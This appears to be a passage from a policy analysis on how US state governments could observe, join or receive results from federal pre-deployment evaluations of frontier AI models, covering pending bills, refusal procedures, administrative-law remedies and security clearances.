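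A separate opt-in covers the verification organizations' work on the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verification organization would report on each developer at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplement. These reports would assess how the company manages risk, so they might contain few or no test scores.

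It isn't clear whether states would get the full reports. One provision lets attorneys general opt in to receiving the reports, but another requires developers to send them a redacted copy, and only two federal officials may demand the unredacted version. An attorney general who found a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce to review it within 30 days. That right would be nearly pointless if states already had the full text, so they would probably get only the redacted copy. In June, Trahan's office described broader state access, to "all non-public information" from the transparency, auditing and verification provisions. The bill does not limit states to redacted copies of the incident reports.

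Attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, whereas the bill uses "shall" and sets a 180-day deadline for the rules on auditors and safety frameworks. An Under Secretary who didn't want states involved could therefore leave the opt-in rules until last or never write them. An attorney general would then have to argue in court that the right to opt in exists without the rules. Trahan's November revision may change these terms.

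Making the attorney general the recipient suits enforcement, because a state that opts in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would normally have to notify federal officials first, and a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause the state's. But a warning that a model can help someone break into a water system is most useful to the people who run water systems, and the bill has no rule on passing reports to them. The Under Secretary must restrict incident reports to people with a specific need to know, which might keep the reports inside the attorney general's office. The bill has a faster route for emergencies. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must, within 24 hours, tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be the state police.

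States would also have to work out what they could keep confidential. The FRONTIER Act exempts verification reports held by the Commerce Department from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it includes no such exemption from state public-records laws. A journalist might therefore get from a state a report that the federal government could withhold, unless the state's own law protected it. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 does exempt cyber threat information shared with states from their records laws, and it also bars states from using that information directly to regulate companies' lawful activity.

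H.R. 8516 has a version of that second rule, which would bar any federal or state agency from using information that a company gives the centre "to regulate the activity of such entity". A state could use what it learned to prepare its hospitals but not to take regulatory action against the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, attorneys general would receive reports partly so that they could sue. Developers would probably share more under H.R. 8516's restriction, but a state that found serious wrongdoing could do less about it. A state should prefer that restriction if it mainly wants to protect its own services, and the FRONTIER Act's approach if it distrusts federal enforcement.

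### Being consulted on what to test

A state can give useful advice without seeing an unreleased model or the test questions. The advice might come from the governor's homeland security adviser, the head of the public health laboratory or the state's chief information officer. These officials would know things the centre may not, such as which control software the state's water utilities use or how many poisoning cases its hospitals could treat at once. In return, the state would have a chance to influence which dangers the tests cover.

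The centre has some experience with state participation. When the Commerce Department announced a consortium for the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, its more than 200 members included state and local governments. They were to help with guidelines and measurement methods, but membership did not give them access to unreleased models. H.R. 8516 and the Young-Cantwell bill would each set up a consortium by statute, but neither lists state governments as members. Read strictly, either bill could exclude states from a role they have already had. Adding "State governments" to the list of members would prevent this.

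Regular group meetings could fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires a federal agency that sets up a group of outside advisers to give public notice and hold mostly open meetings. In 1995 Congress exempted certain meetings between federal and state officials, but only for programmes in which the two levels of government share responsibility. The centre's testing would be hard to describe that way at present. The centre could avoid these requirements by asking states for their views one at a time.

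Federal officials can consult a state and still run the tests they had already planned, and a state that never sees the test plan may not find out that they ignored its advice. A state may also be concerned about problems such as fraud against its benefits system, which costs it money but has little to do with chemical weapons or the centre's other main subjects.

### Observing

The closest precedent for deeper involvement is a policy statement from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants. *Cooperation With States at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants and Other Nuclear Production or Utilization Facilities*, issued in 1989 and amended in 1992, lets state representatives observe federal inspections and, on stricter terms, help carry them out. The federal government has almost exclusive authority over radiation safety at these plants, so state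 participation is compatible with a single national standard.

The State Liaison Officer, whom the governor appoints, sends a request to observe to the NRC's regional office, where the regional administrator must approve it. The state then arranges site access and training with the plant's operator. Normally one or two people attend. Under the NRC's protocol for observers, the state is responsible for making sure they are technically competent. The observers stay with the NRC inspectors and speak to the operator's staff through the inspectors. They do not receive proprietary information or plant security details. If they know about an unannounced inspection, they must keep it secret, and if they notice a safety problem, they must promptly tell the inspector in charge.

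States may not disclose an inspection's findings until the NRC has released its report. If a state reaches a substantially different conclusion from the NRC's, it sends its view to the NRC in writing, and the NRC makes that correspondence public after reviewing it.

Similar rules could work for a CAISSI evaluation. The observer might come from a state technology office or a public university. A competent observer could tell whether the testers ran the planned tests and whether the final summary matched the results. This may be the most valuable information for a state that suspects political interference, and the state could learn it without having its own copy of the model.

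AI evaluations, however, are harder to observe than nuclear inspections. An experienced observer at a nuclear plant can see a corroded pipe, but much of an AI evaluation consists of automated runs that produce thousands of pages of logs. An observer would learn little from these runs without reading the logs, which may include instructions for real attacks. An observer without the skill or time to read them might lend the state's credibility to a test they could not judge.

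The rule on public statements would also need to change. The NRC routinely publishes inspection reports, so states usually don't have to stay silent for long. But the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, so a state that promised to wait for the federal report might never be able to speak. A better agreement would set a date after which the state could at least announce that it disagreed, without revealing dangerous details.

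### Lending staff

State employees can already work inside federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The two governments sign an agreement that states who pays the salary and how long the assignment lasts, which can be up to two years with an extension of up to two more. The work must concern and benefit both governments. During the assignment, the employee must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws and the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime to leak confidential company information obtained through the job.

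The centre gets an extra evaluator, and the state later gets back someone who knows how federal testing works. During the loan, the state learns very little about particular models. Its employee might spend months working with an unreleased system whose safeguards are off and be unable to tell the governor anything about it. Developers may find this form the easiest to accept because the state learns so little. The employee works under federal supervision and might count as federal staff under a testing agreement, depending on its wording.

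Section 432 of the June draft would require an outside "temporary fellow" and the head of the federal agency to certify, before the fellow starts AI work for the agency, that the fellow will not perform inherently governmental functions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* describes them as contractors, consultants or fellows, so the rule may not cover a state employee on loan. If it did, the employee could probably still run tests and write up results but could not make an official decision for the centre.

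The arrangement goes wrong if the employee's loyalties are unclear. A state might expect private updates, which would put its employee at risk of prosecution, or the centre might assume the employee was sending them and withhold sensitive work. The state could also lose the employee to the centre, because the June draft would let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, which few states could match. The employee might also have to wait for a security clearance before joining classified tests.

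### Testing jointly

In a joint test, state employees run part of the evaluation themselves while still working for the state. The NRC allows something like this at nuclear plants, but on much stricter terms than it sets for observation. The state must propose a written agreement identifying the inspections it wants to help with. The state's education, training and qualification requirements for inspectors must follow the NRC's own. An NRC representative oversees the work and may accompany state inspectors until they have shown they can inspect on their own. Only the NRC takes enforcement action. It reviews the arrangement after at least six months, and either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

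Illinois has used such an agreement to station its own resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they take part in NRC inspections. The NRC will not consider a state's proposal for an independent inspection programme without close cooperation and federal oversight.

The AI centre has also tested models jointly with a foreign government. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They ran separate but complementary tests and published their findings together. A state could copy this arrangement if the developer gave it access. Each government could keep some of its test questions private, and could notice if the other's results looked wrong.

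Britain brought a well-funded institute with its own researchers, but a state would need to offer something else. Its best contribution may be a realistic target. It could supply a replica of a city's water-control system on an isolated network, so testers could see whether a model could break into equipment that people depend on. The state would get detailed results from the part of the test it ran and learn which weaknesses to repair.

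The testing programme in the U.S. Senate bill by Young and Cantwell might provide a legal basis for this, but its confidentiality clause would restrict what a state could see. Access to material that a company considers confidential "shall be limited to the contributing private sector person and the Institute", meaning NIST. Read literally, the clause also excludes the Energy Department's laboratories, which are supposed to help run the tests, so the drafters may not have intended it to be so strict. A state could see only the material that the company chose to leave unmarked, or it would have to test open models instead. The laboratories would also normally have to be paid for their resources, and the bill does not settle how much of that cost a state partner would bear.

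Two teams can easily get different results from the same model if one writes better prompts, gives an agent more time or connects it to better tools. In a joint report, the partners may hide such a disagreement behind vague wording, or the disagreement may delay publication. To avoid this, they would need to agree in advance that each could publish its own figures, subject to the same security review.

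### Carrying out a delegated part

The centre might instead assign a defined task to a state and use the result, but none of the bills would let it delegate part of its testing. Trahan's office described the June draft as "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the federal law on children's online privacy (COPPA) and the Clean Air Act. The comparison with COPPA is fair, since state attorneys general can sue companies under that law. Under the Clean Air Act, however, states write plans to meet federal air standards and issue permits to polluters, and the draft gives them no comparable administrative role.

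Nuclear regulation also has a delegated programme, though Congress kept reactors under federal control. Since 1959 the Atomic Energy Act has allowed a governor to sign an agreement under which the state takes over regulating many radioactive materials used in hospitals and industry. About 40 states have done so. The NRC reviews their programmes and can take the authority back.

A similar division might suit AI. The danger from a mishandled radioactive source in a hospital is mostly local, whereas a reactor accident can cross state lines. By that reasoning, tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks should be federal, like reactor oversight, because a failure would affect the whole country. A state could more sensibly test local matters, such as how a released model handles applications for the state's benefits or whether it gives accurate advice about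 the state's evacuation routes. Those tests wouldn't require access to secret information, and the centre has little reason to do them itself.

The FRONTIER Act would allow a more indirect kind of delegation. A verification organization could subcontract part of an assessment to "an organization with specialized expertise", and the bill text does not require the subcontractor to be private, so a state university's laboratory could seek the work. The laboratory would have to meet the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules as the organization that hired it, and the developer would have commissioned the review. The state would gain expertise from the work, but no right for its government to see the findings.

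Delegation also leaves the centre dependent on work it doesn't fully control. A state might cut the budget or lose its only specialist halfway through a test. If several states tested the same model with different methods, the centre would have to decide which results to trust, and might find it quicker to repeat the work.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear plant stands in one state, which makes it fairly easy to decide who may attend an inspection. The NRC's 1992 amendment extended participation to adjacent states, meaning those within the emergency planning zone of roughly ten miles around a plant. A frontier model has no such zone, since its developer may have headquarters in California and train the model in Texas, while people use it in every state. If each state sent two observers to an evaluation, the total would be 100, more than any developer would accept or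 any test team could manage.

Someone would have to choose which states take part. Giving the seat to the developer's home state would favour California, which knows the industry best but also depends on it for jobs and taxes. Governors could instead pick two or three states in rotation to represent the rest. The other states would get a second-hand account, and Texas might not trust California's version any more than the federal government's. Rotation still seems better, particularly if the representatives came from states led by different parties, because it would keep the number of people small and make it harder for one party to control what the states heard.

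The NRC also has legal power over the companies it inspects. A plant operator needs a federal licence and cannot turn inspectors away. An AI developer that disliked having state observers, however, could stop cooperating with CAISI, and the federal government might then lose its own access to the model. Compulsory testing of the kind Blackburn proposes would remove that risk.

Inspectors check a nuclear plant against its licence and published regulations, so a state and the NRC can argue about whether a particular valve meets a particular rule. Frontier AI evaluations usually have no agreed pass mark, so two honest evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. State participation would expose such disagreements but not settle them.

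Timing may be the most practical difference between nuclear inspections and model evaluations. The NRC inspects the same plants for decades, so a state that gets its approval late can attend the next inspection. A pre-deployment evaluation may last only a few weeks, and the model may be public before a state has identified which official to ask. A state that wanted to observe or join would need to agree terms with the centre and the developer before the model was ready to test.

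## Requests, refusals and the duty to give reasons

A state can ask to join a federal evaluation, but federal officials don't have to reply. No federal statute or published rule specifies whom the state should ask, sets a deadline for the reply or lists acceptable grounds for refusal. No AI bill in Congress appears to require a federal body to explain a refusal to the state. Older laws on wildlife, offshore drilling and nuclear waste do require explanations to states, and under one of them, federal officials who keep ignoring a state's questions must stop work in that state.

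A reason is useful to a state even when its request is refused. If its chosen observer lacks a security clearance, the state can start the clearance process or send someone else. An official who refuses a request because the state's governor belongs to the other party must either admit it or give a false written reason, which a court or congressional committee may later check against the record.

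### How a request would work

Congress, or the Commerce Department by its own rule, could borrow most of a procedure for AI testing from other fields. The procedure would have to specify who may make requests. Under offshore leasing law, governors can submit recommendations, and local executives must send theirs to the governor before submitting them to the federal government. The nuclear waste statute lets a state legislature ask questions too. Since evaluations are short and the centre is small, the most practical choice is probably one office in each state, named by the governor, that forwards requests from the health department or the utility regulator. The FRONTIER Act would work through attorneys general instead, but developers would be nervous about a prosecutor's office asking to watch a test.

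The state also needs a federal office to send its requests to. In May NIST described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, but named no equivalent contact for states.

A good request would give an official enough information to decide without writing back. It would identify the evaluation, what the state wants to do (such as receive results or observe) and why the subject matters to the state. It would name the people involved, with their qualifications, clearances and any financial ties to developers. It would also disclose whether the state's public-records law could force it to release what it learns, and whether the state is investigating or suing the developer, though a state might prefer to leave both out.

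Developers often keep unreleased models secret, so many states would hear about a pre-deployment evaluation too late to make a request, if they heard at all. A standing request would help. For example, a state could ask once a year to observe any biological evaluation, and the centre could vet the state's observers before there was a model to test.

Deadlines in existing law are too long for a test that lasts a few weeks. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the nuclear waste statute allows 30 days. Thirty days would be reasonable for a standing request, but the centre would have to answer a request about an evaluation already under way within about three working days.

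The permitted grounds for refusal should form a closed list, or the centre will be able to cite "national security" for any refusal. The centre should be able to refuse if the state's people lack a clearance or skills the test requires, if they have a conflict of interest, if there is no room, or if they would arrive too late to join without disrupting the work. The developer's objection should also be a ground for refusal, provided the centre has asked the developer. The list should not include a state's AI laws or its governor's politics.

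An official with good reason to keep a state out of the test room may still have no good reason to refuse it a summary. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. By the same principle, the centre would have to consider offering a state a smaller role before refusing it altogether. Technology may eventually make smaller roles easier to offer. In March, the centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A state might one day contribute private test questions without seeing the model or showing the developer the questions.

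The Energy Department's rule on refusing records requests is a good template for the statement of reasons. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires a written reply, signed by a responsible official, that cites the specific exemption and briefly explains how it applies to the record. The official must also explain why the department will not release the record voluntarily. That last requirement would be valuable in AI testing, where almost everything is voluntary, because an official who said that the law does not require the centre to admit the requester would still have to explain why the centre chose not to.

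The letter should then tell the state how to get the decision reviewed. A Federal Maritime Commission rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Denial of applications and notice thereof*, requires the commission to mention any further remedies when it denies a request on procedural grounds. States impose similar duties on their own agencies. A provision published by the Washington State Legislature requires a state agency that declines to hold a formal hearing to give the applicant brief written reasons and describe any administrative review available.

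The reviewer must be someone other than the person who refused. NIST's director was still the centre's acting head in early November, so an appeal from the centre to NIST would have gone back to the same person. The deputy secretary of commerce would be a better reviewer.

### What the AI bills provide

The FRONTIER Act contains most of a good refusal procedure, but the procedure is for developers. Under Section 8 of the bill text on Trahan's House website, the Commerce Secretary would have to support a final order suspending a model with a written statement of the facts and the principal reasons. A developer under a provisional order would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to hand over the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

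A developer could also apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary would have 14 days to decide and would have to explain a denial in writing. If the developer sued over a final order, the federal district court in Washington would have to set a schedule within 10 days.

States would get much less. When an attorney general disputes a redaction, the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to give reasons for the outcome, and it doesn't provide for removing a redaction that fails the review. The bill has no procedure for a state that wants to join an evaluation, so it has no clause on refusing a state.

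The difference is partly justified, because a suspension order could cost a company billions of dollars, while a state left out of a test loses information. But a drafter who wanted to protect states could do so in about a page by adapting the bill's wording on reasons and deadlines.

States would also be entitled to less information under the July bill than under the June draft. In the June draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), private auditors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if catastrophe was imminent. Under the July bill, an auditor that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, but telling states about violations would be optional. A state might therefore not know to ask to help test a dangerous model.

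Under the U.S. Senate bill by Young and Cantwell, the centre could refuse a state's request for information a company marks confidential, because only the centre and that company could see it. The bill lets NIST's director share aggregated information, with identifying details removed, with the public and other agencies. A state could ask for this as a partial acceptance of its request, though the director could decline. The bill requires criteria for keeping out entities controlled by certain foreign governments, such as China's, but sets none for admitting or refusing a U.S. state.

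A state whose request is refused could also cite the clause in Lieu and Obernolte's American Leadership in AI Act about increasing states' understanding of AI. But such a general statement of purpose rarely obliges an agency to take a specific action, and a briefing or a web page might satisfy it.

### Four existing duties and what silence costs

Four federal laws show how Congress has handled the duty to explain. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The other three apply to particular subjects, and none covers AI testing. They appear here in order of how serious the consequences are if federal officials never reply, most serious first.

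| Law | What officials owe | Time limit | If they say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Policy Act, 42 U.S.C. 10137 | The information a state requested, or reasons for withholding it | 30 days, then 30 more after an objection to the president | The Energy Department must suspend its repository work in the state |
| Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, 43 U.S.C. 1345 | Written reasons for accepting or rejecting a governor's recommendations | None for the reply | The state can sue, and may hold up a lease sale |
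| Endangered Species Act, 16 U.S.C. 1533(i) | A written justification for rejecting a state agency's comments or petition | None for the justification | The state can sue to obtain the justification |
| APA, 5 U.S.C. 555(e) | A brief statement of grounds for denying a written request | "Prompt" | The state can sue over the delay, if the section applies |

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act applies to states where the Energy Department is studying or building a permanent repository for nuclear waste. If the department misses the first deadline for answering a state's request for information, the governor or legislature may send a formal objection to the president. If another 30 days pass without a reply, the department must suspend its work until it answers the state. The department may always answer by explaining why it can't provide the information, which is enough to avoid the suspension.

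That remedy would backfire in AI testing. Suspending work on a repository protects a state that fears the waste, because the repository stays unbuilt. But if CAISI suspended an evaluation, nothing in the voluntary agreements, as NIST has described them, would stop the developer from releasing the model untested, which would leave a state worried about biological weapons worse off.

Offshore leasing offers a better model. The governor of an affected state has 60 days to comment on the size, timing or location of a proposed sale of drilling rights. The interior secretary must accept the recommendations if they strike a reasonable balance between the national interest and the well-being of the state's citizens, and must explain the decision in writing either way. A court can overturn the secretary's judgment on that balance if it is arbitrary or capricious, meaning roughly that it lacks a reasoned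 basis. The law also authorizes cooperative agreements with states to share information, use each other's experts and monitor operations jointly, and Congress could adopt a nearly identical provision for AI evaluations.

The Endangered Species Act requires federal officials to justify their decision to a state agency when they adopt a regulation that conflicts with the agency's comments, or decline to adopt one for which it petitioned. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent department, handles most marine species under the act, so it already has to give state agencies these justifications. The act sets no automatic penalty for failing to provide one. A state would have to give 60 days' notice and then sue, a delay that is tolerable in species protection but too long for a model test.

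The APA is the only one of the four entries in the table that a state could use against CAISSI today. Section 555(e), as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires an agency that denies all or part of a written request to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. The request must come from an "interested person", and the APA's definition of a person includes public organizations other than federal agencies, so a state qualifies.

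The duty to give reasons applies only to a request made "in connection with any agency proceeding". The APA's definitions, as reproduced by the Bureau of Land Management, limit proceedings to rulemaking, adjudication and licensing, and a model evaluation under a voluntary agreement doesn't appear to be any of these. The state would argue that the decision on its own request is an adjudication. The APA uses that word for nearly any process that ends in a final decision other than a rule, and its definition of "relief" covers action that benefits a person who applied for it. The centre's lawyers could reasonably respond that an invitation to a voluntary test isn't a benefit that anyone can apply for, though the state's argument is reasonable too. Congress could settle the question by requiring the centre to give reasons.

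FOIA would be a useful supplement. A state agency can use it to request the centre's existing records about an evaluation, and the centre must give reasons if it refuses. But FOIA does not give anyone a right to join a test.

### What a court could do

Courts generally presume that someone harmed by an agency's final action may challenge it, and the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "agency action" includes denials and failures to act. A state refused a place in a federal evaluation would still have trouble getting a judge to consider whether it deserved one.

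Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and determines rights or has legal consequences. A state has no legal right to join a voluntary evaluation, so the centre could argue that its refusal had no legal effect. The state would also have to show that the refusal harmed it concretely, perhaps by leaving its public hospitals unprepared for a danger the test revealed.

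Agency discretion would probably be the larger obstacle. The APA bars judicial review of decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this bar where a court would have no meaningful standard for judging the decision. A court would have little basis for judging a refusal by the centre, because the centre has no statute of its own and NIST's powers to work with states are all optional. The separate White House testing framework might contain standards, but it was still unpublished in September.

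A court might still hear a complaint about missing reasons. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that it could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, but it went on to consider whether the agency should have sought public comment first. By analogy, a court might be unable to review the centre's choice of partners but able to enforce a duty to explain it. No court seems to have tested this argument on a request like this one.

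If the state got that far, it would probably win only a better explanation of the refusal. Butte County in California opposed a tribe's planned casino and sent the Interior Department a report disputing the tribe's historical claim to the land. An official replied that the department was not inclined to revisit the matter. In *Butte County v. Hogen* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the reply did not give the reasons Section 555(e) requires and sent the case back. The department then considered the report, explained why it had reached the same conclusion, and won in the same court in 2018.

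Security agencies have no general exemption from this duty. In *Amerijet International v. Pistole* (2014), the same court sent back some of the Transportation Security Administration's refusals to let a cargo airline use different screening procedures because the agency had not adequately explained its decisions.

Congress could give states a stronger claim by writing that the centre "shall" admit a qualified state unless a listed ground applies. A judge could then check whether the ground did apply. Even then, a court would normally set aside an unlawful refusal and tell the centre to decide again. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but can't dictate the result where the agency has discretion.

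Most evaluations would be over before any of this happened. A state could ask for an emergency order, but judges are reluctant to override officials on security matters at short notice, and few would send an unvetted observer into a classified test. Releasing the model might not end the case, because courts sometimes hear disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for review. The Supreme Court did so in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), which concerned federal contracts that lasted less than two years. A ruling in such a case would help the state with the next model.

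A state whose request is refused may get faster results from the new Congress. Lau and colleagues describe many investigations that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised, including oversight of AI companies. A committee can ask the centre for its correspondence with a state and subpoena it if necessary. This route depends on the state having allies on the committee, which is a good reason not to make it the only form of review.

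### Would reasons become boilerplate?

Many refusal letters would give boilerplate reasons, because officials who write the same kind of letter every week come to reuse an inoffensive paragraph. Federal agencies answering records requests claimed FOIA exemptions so broadly that in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) the D.C. Circuit required the government to produce an itemized index linking each withheld passage to a specific exemption.

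Courts can sometimes distinguish an actual reason from a stock phrase. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the Drug Enforcement Administration had rejected a company's claim that it could not afford a bond, writing that the claim was "not adequately supported". The court considered this a conclusion rather than an explanation, but upheld the decision because internal memoranda from the time contained the agency's reasoning.

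A written reason also limits what the government can argue later. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, so government lawyers can't substitute better ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states and others challenged the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the department's stated reason did not match the evidence of how it had decided. If an agency copied the same stock reason into letters to all fifty states, a court could easily compare that reason with the record in the same way.

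The centre could make it harder to rely on stock reasons by stating in each refusal letter what the state would have to change to be admitted. It could also publish how many requests it refused each year on each ground. If it cited a lack of room in most refusals, Congress would know that the problem was space or staff. These steps would not guarantee honest reasons, but even a vague letter gives the state something to challenge.

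### Would the procedure delay the test?

The objection about delay is more serious. Under Executive Order 14409 the federal review lasts at most 30 days, and a developer that has announced a release date won't postpone it while a state and the federal government exchange letters. Answering requests would also add to CAISI's workload. If all 50 states had asked to join each of its first 40 evaluations, it would have had to send 2,000 replies.

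Standing requests would reduce that to about 50 decisions a year, most of them made when no test was pending. The rules would also have to specify that a request never pauses a test, even if the centre misses its deadline. Any request still unanswered by then should go automatically to the deputy secretary, with a notice to Congress. Automatic admission would be too risky, because a busy week at the centre could then let an unvetted person into a test of a model with its safeguards off.

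Answering requests would still take some work. For a late request, someone at the centre has to check clearances and telephone the developer during the busiest weeks of a test. A considered answer is worth a few hours of that work, but not a formal hearing for every refused state.

### An invented example: three weeks before release

This hypothetical case assumes that Congress has adopted the deadlines suggested above. A developer has announced that it will release a model on Monday 22 March 2027 and that CAISSI is testing it for biological risks. On Monday 1 March, a state health department asks to send an epidemiologist and a laboratory director to observe the testing. The department wants to know whether the model could help someone cause an outbreak that its laboratories would be slow to recognize.

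An inadequate refusal might read:

> Thank you for your interest in the Center's work. We cannot accommodate your request at this time because of national security and proprietary concerns. We value our partnership with state governments and look forward to collaborating in the future.

The centre could send this letter to any state about any test. The department cannot tell whether the problem is its employees, the developer or the classified material, or whether anyone considered giving it a smaller role. It does not know who made the decision or where to appeal.

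An adequate refusal, sent on Thursday 4 March, might read:

> You asked us to let two employees observe our biological evaluation of the model due for release on 22 March. We cannot admit them, but we can offer your department a smaller role. The test plan contains classified information, and neither employee has a security clearance. We cannot obtain clearances for them before the release. Our agreement with the developer also allows access only to federal staff. On 2 March we asked the developer to admit your employees to the unclassified sessions, and it declined the next day. Their qualifications played no part in our decision. If you send us your data on laboratory delays by 9 March, our evaluators will use them to judge how much harm an outbreak could do. With the developer's consent, we will brief your laboratory director on 22 March about unclassified findings that affect hospitals.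 We will also treat your letter as a standing request for the next year and sponsor one employee for a clearance. A classified annex explains why we classified part of the test plan. Your state's homeland security adviser has the necessary clearance and may read it at our office. You have until 8 March to ask the deputy secretary of commerce to review this decision, and you will receive a reply by 11 March. Testing will continue in the meantime.

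The department now knows that sending a different epidemiologist would not help unless the developer changed its mind, so it might call the developer directly. If the deputy secretary overruled the centre on 11 March, 11 days would remain before the model's release. Under the nuclear waste timetable, the first reply would not have been due until 31 March, nine days after the release.

The annex might explain that the testers concentrated on one pathogen because intelligence agencies believe a particular group is trying to obtain it. Naming the pathogen in the open letter could reveal to the group what the government knows. The letter can omit the pathogen, the group and the source and still be true. The department only needs to know that the plan contains classified material its employees can't see.

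Officials could easily use an annex to hide the real reason for a refusal, so the annex should only add detail to a ground that already appears in the open letter. For example, an official who refused the department because the state's governor had criticized the president could not cite "clearances" in the letter and give the real reason in the annex. The homeland security adviser could read the annex and tell the governor whether it supports the stated ground, without revealing its contents. A state with no cleared official could ask the Commerce Department's inspector general to make the same check.

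The FRONTIER Act would use a similar arrangement for Congress. The Secretary's notices about emergency orders would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled a Chinese-owned company to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farms. That guarantee protects a "person", and the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state is not a person for that purpose, so states would need Congress to give them an equivalent right.

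If the developer had never announced the model, a detailed refusal would reveal that the model existed and that the government was worried about its biological capabilities. Under FOIA, agencies in that position may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The centre could do the same, but it would have to give the same answer when there was no secret model, or states would soon learn that the answer meant there was one. It could avoid much of the problem by answering a standing request months earlier, when its letter would not refer to any particular model.

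## Secrecy, security clearances and company secrets

The health department in the invented example lacked both security clearances and the developer's consent, and would have had to obtain each separately. An evaluation can involve classified information, controlled unclassified information and trade secrets, and a state has to satisfy different people to get access to each.

### Classified, controlled and proprietary information

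Federal law restricts the disclosure of classified information. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials the president designates may classify information if they determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, according to The IT Law Wiki. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* (2014) requires the president to set access procedures that bind every agency.

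To see classified material, a person normally needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know". A need to know means that an official has decided the person's work requires that particular information, so a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read classified AI test results. State employees, like federal ones, can face up to 10 years in prison under the Espionage Act for leaking national defence information.

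Only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls can be classified. Federal test questions and results meet that condition, but a private developer's model normally does not, however dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats it as secret no matter who produces it. A developer's own biological or cyber tests are usually unclassified, so a state could ask the company for those results even if it could not see the federal ones.

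Controlled unclassified information is unclassified federal information that agencies must protect and may share only under set rules. A 2010 executive order set up a public registry listing the permitted categories and the procedures for protecting, sharing and eventually releasing each one. Agency staff decide whether a document belongs in a category. Recipients generally need a lawful government purpose but no security clearance, so a state health official could qualify. Someone who mishandles the document may lose access or their job. There is no general criminal penalty, although the law behind a particular category may add one.

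A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training methods and the design of safeguards could all qualify. The developer decides who may see them, usually by contract, and courts get involved only if there is a dispute. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who leak a company's secrets face dismissal and up to a year in prison. The act doesn't cover ordinary state employees, so a developer would have to rely on state law and any contract the state had signed.

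One page of a test log can fall under all three sets of rules. Suppose an unreleased model explains how to disable a controller used in water treatment. The tester's prompt might be classified because it draws on intelligence about a foreign hacking group. The controller's weakness might be controlled information, and the model's step-by-step reasoning might reveal how the developer trained it. If the centre deleted the prompt, a state engineer without a clearance might be able to read the rest, but only with the developer's permission.

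### How state officials obtain classified information

The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) sets the rules for giving state officials security clearances. A state official needs a federal agency as sponsor, and the sponsor decides whether the official is eligible. Access is limited to Secret, the middle of the three classification levels, unless the sponsor finds that the official has a demonstrated and foreseeable need for higher access. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) processes the application if the sponsor asks, normally at the sponsor's expense. If CAISI wanted a state scientist to take part in a classified test, the Commerce Department could sponsor the scientist and would probably have to pay DHS to process the application.

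Governors can get access more easily, without a background investigation, if they sign a non-disclosure agreement and the official granting access finds no disqualifying conduct. Under the order, a governor "may" be granted access, so federal officials can refuse. The governor also cannot pass the access on to anyone else. This is a serious limit in AI testing because few governors could judge a log of a model attempting a cyberattack, and an adviser who could might not be allowed to read it.

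The order's definition of state personnel includes elected and appointed officials, police, firefighters, public health and medical professionals, and emergency managers. It easily covers a scientist at a state public health laboratory. A machine-learning researcher at a state university fits the definition less well, but could qualify as a contractor or grantee of the state under the separate security programme for industry.

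A person with a clearance also needs an approved place to read classified documents. A state may keep Secret documents only in a room that DHS or another authorized agency has inspected and accredited, and the head of the state body must sign a security agreement. A site in the state may hold anything above Secret only if a federal agency runs the site full time. Many states already have an approved room at a fusion centre, where state police and federal agencies share threat information. The agency that controls each computer network sets separate rules for it. Without a network account, a state scientist would have to travel to the centre to read the logs.

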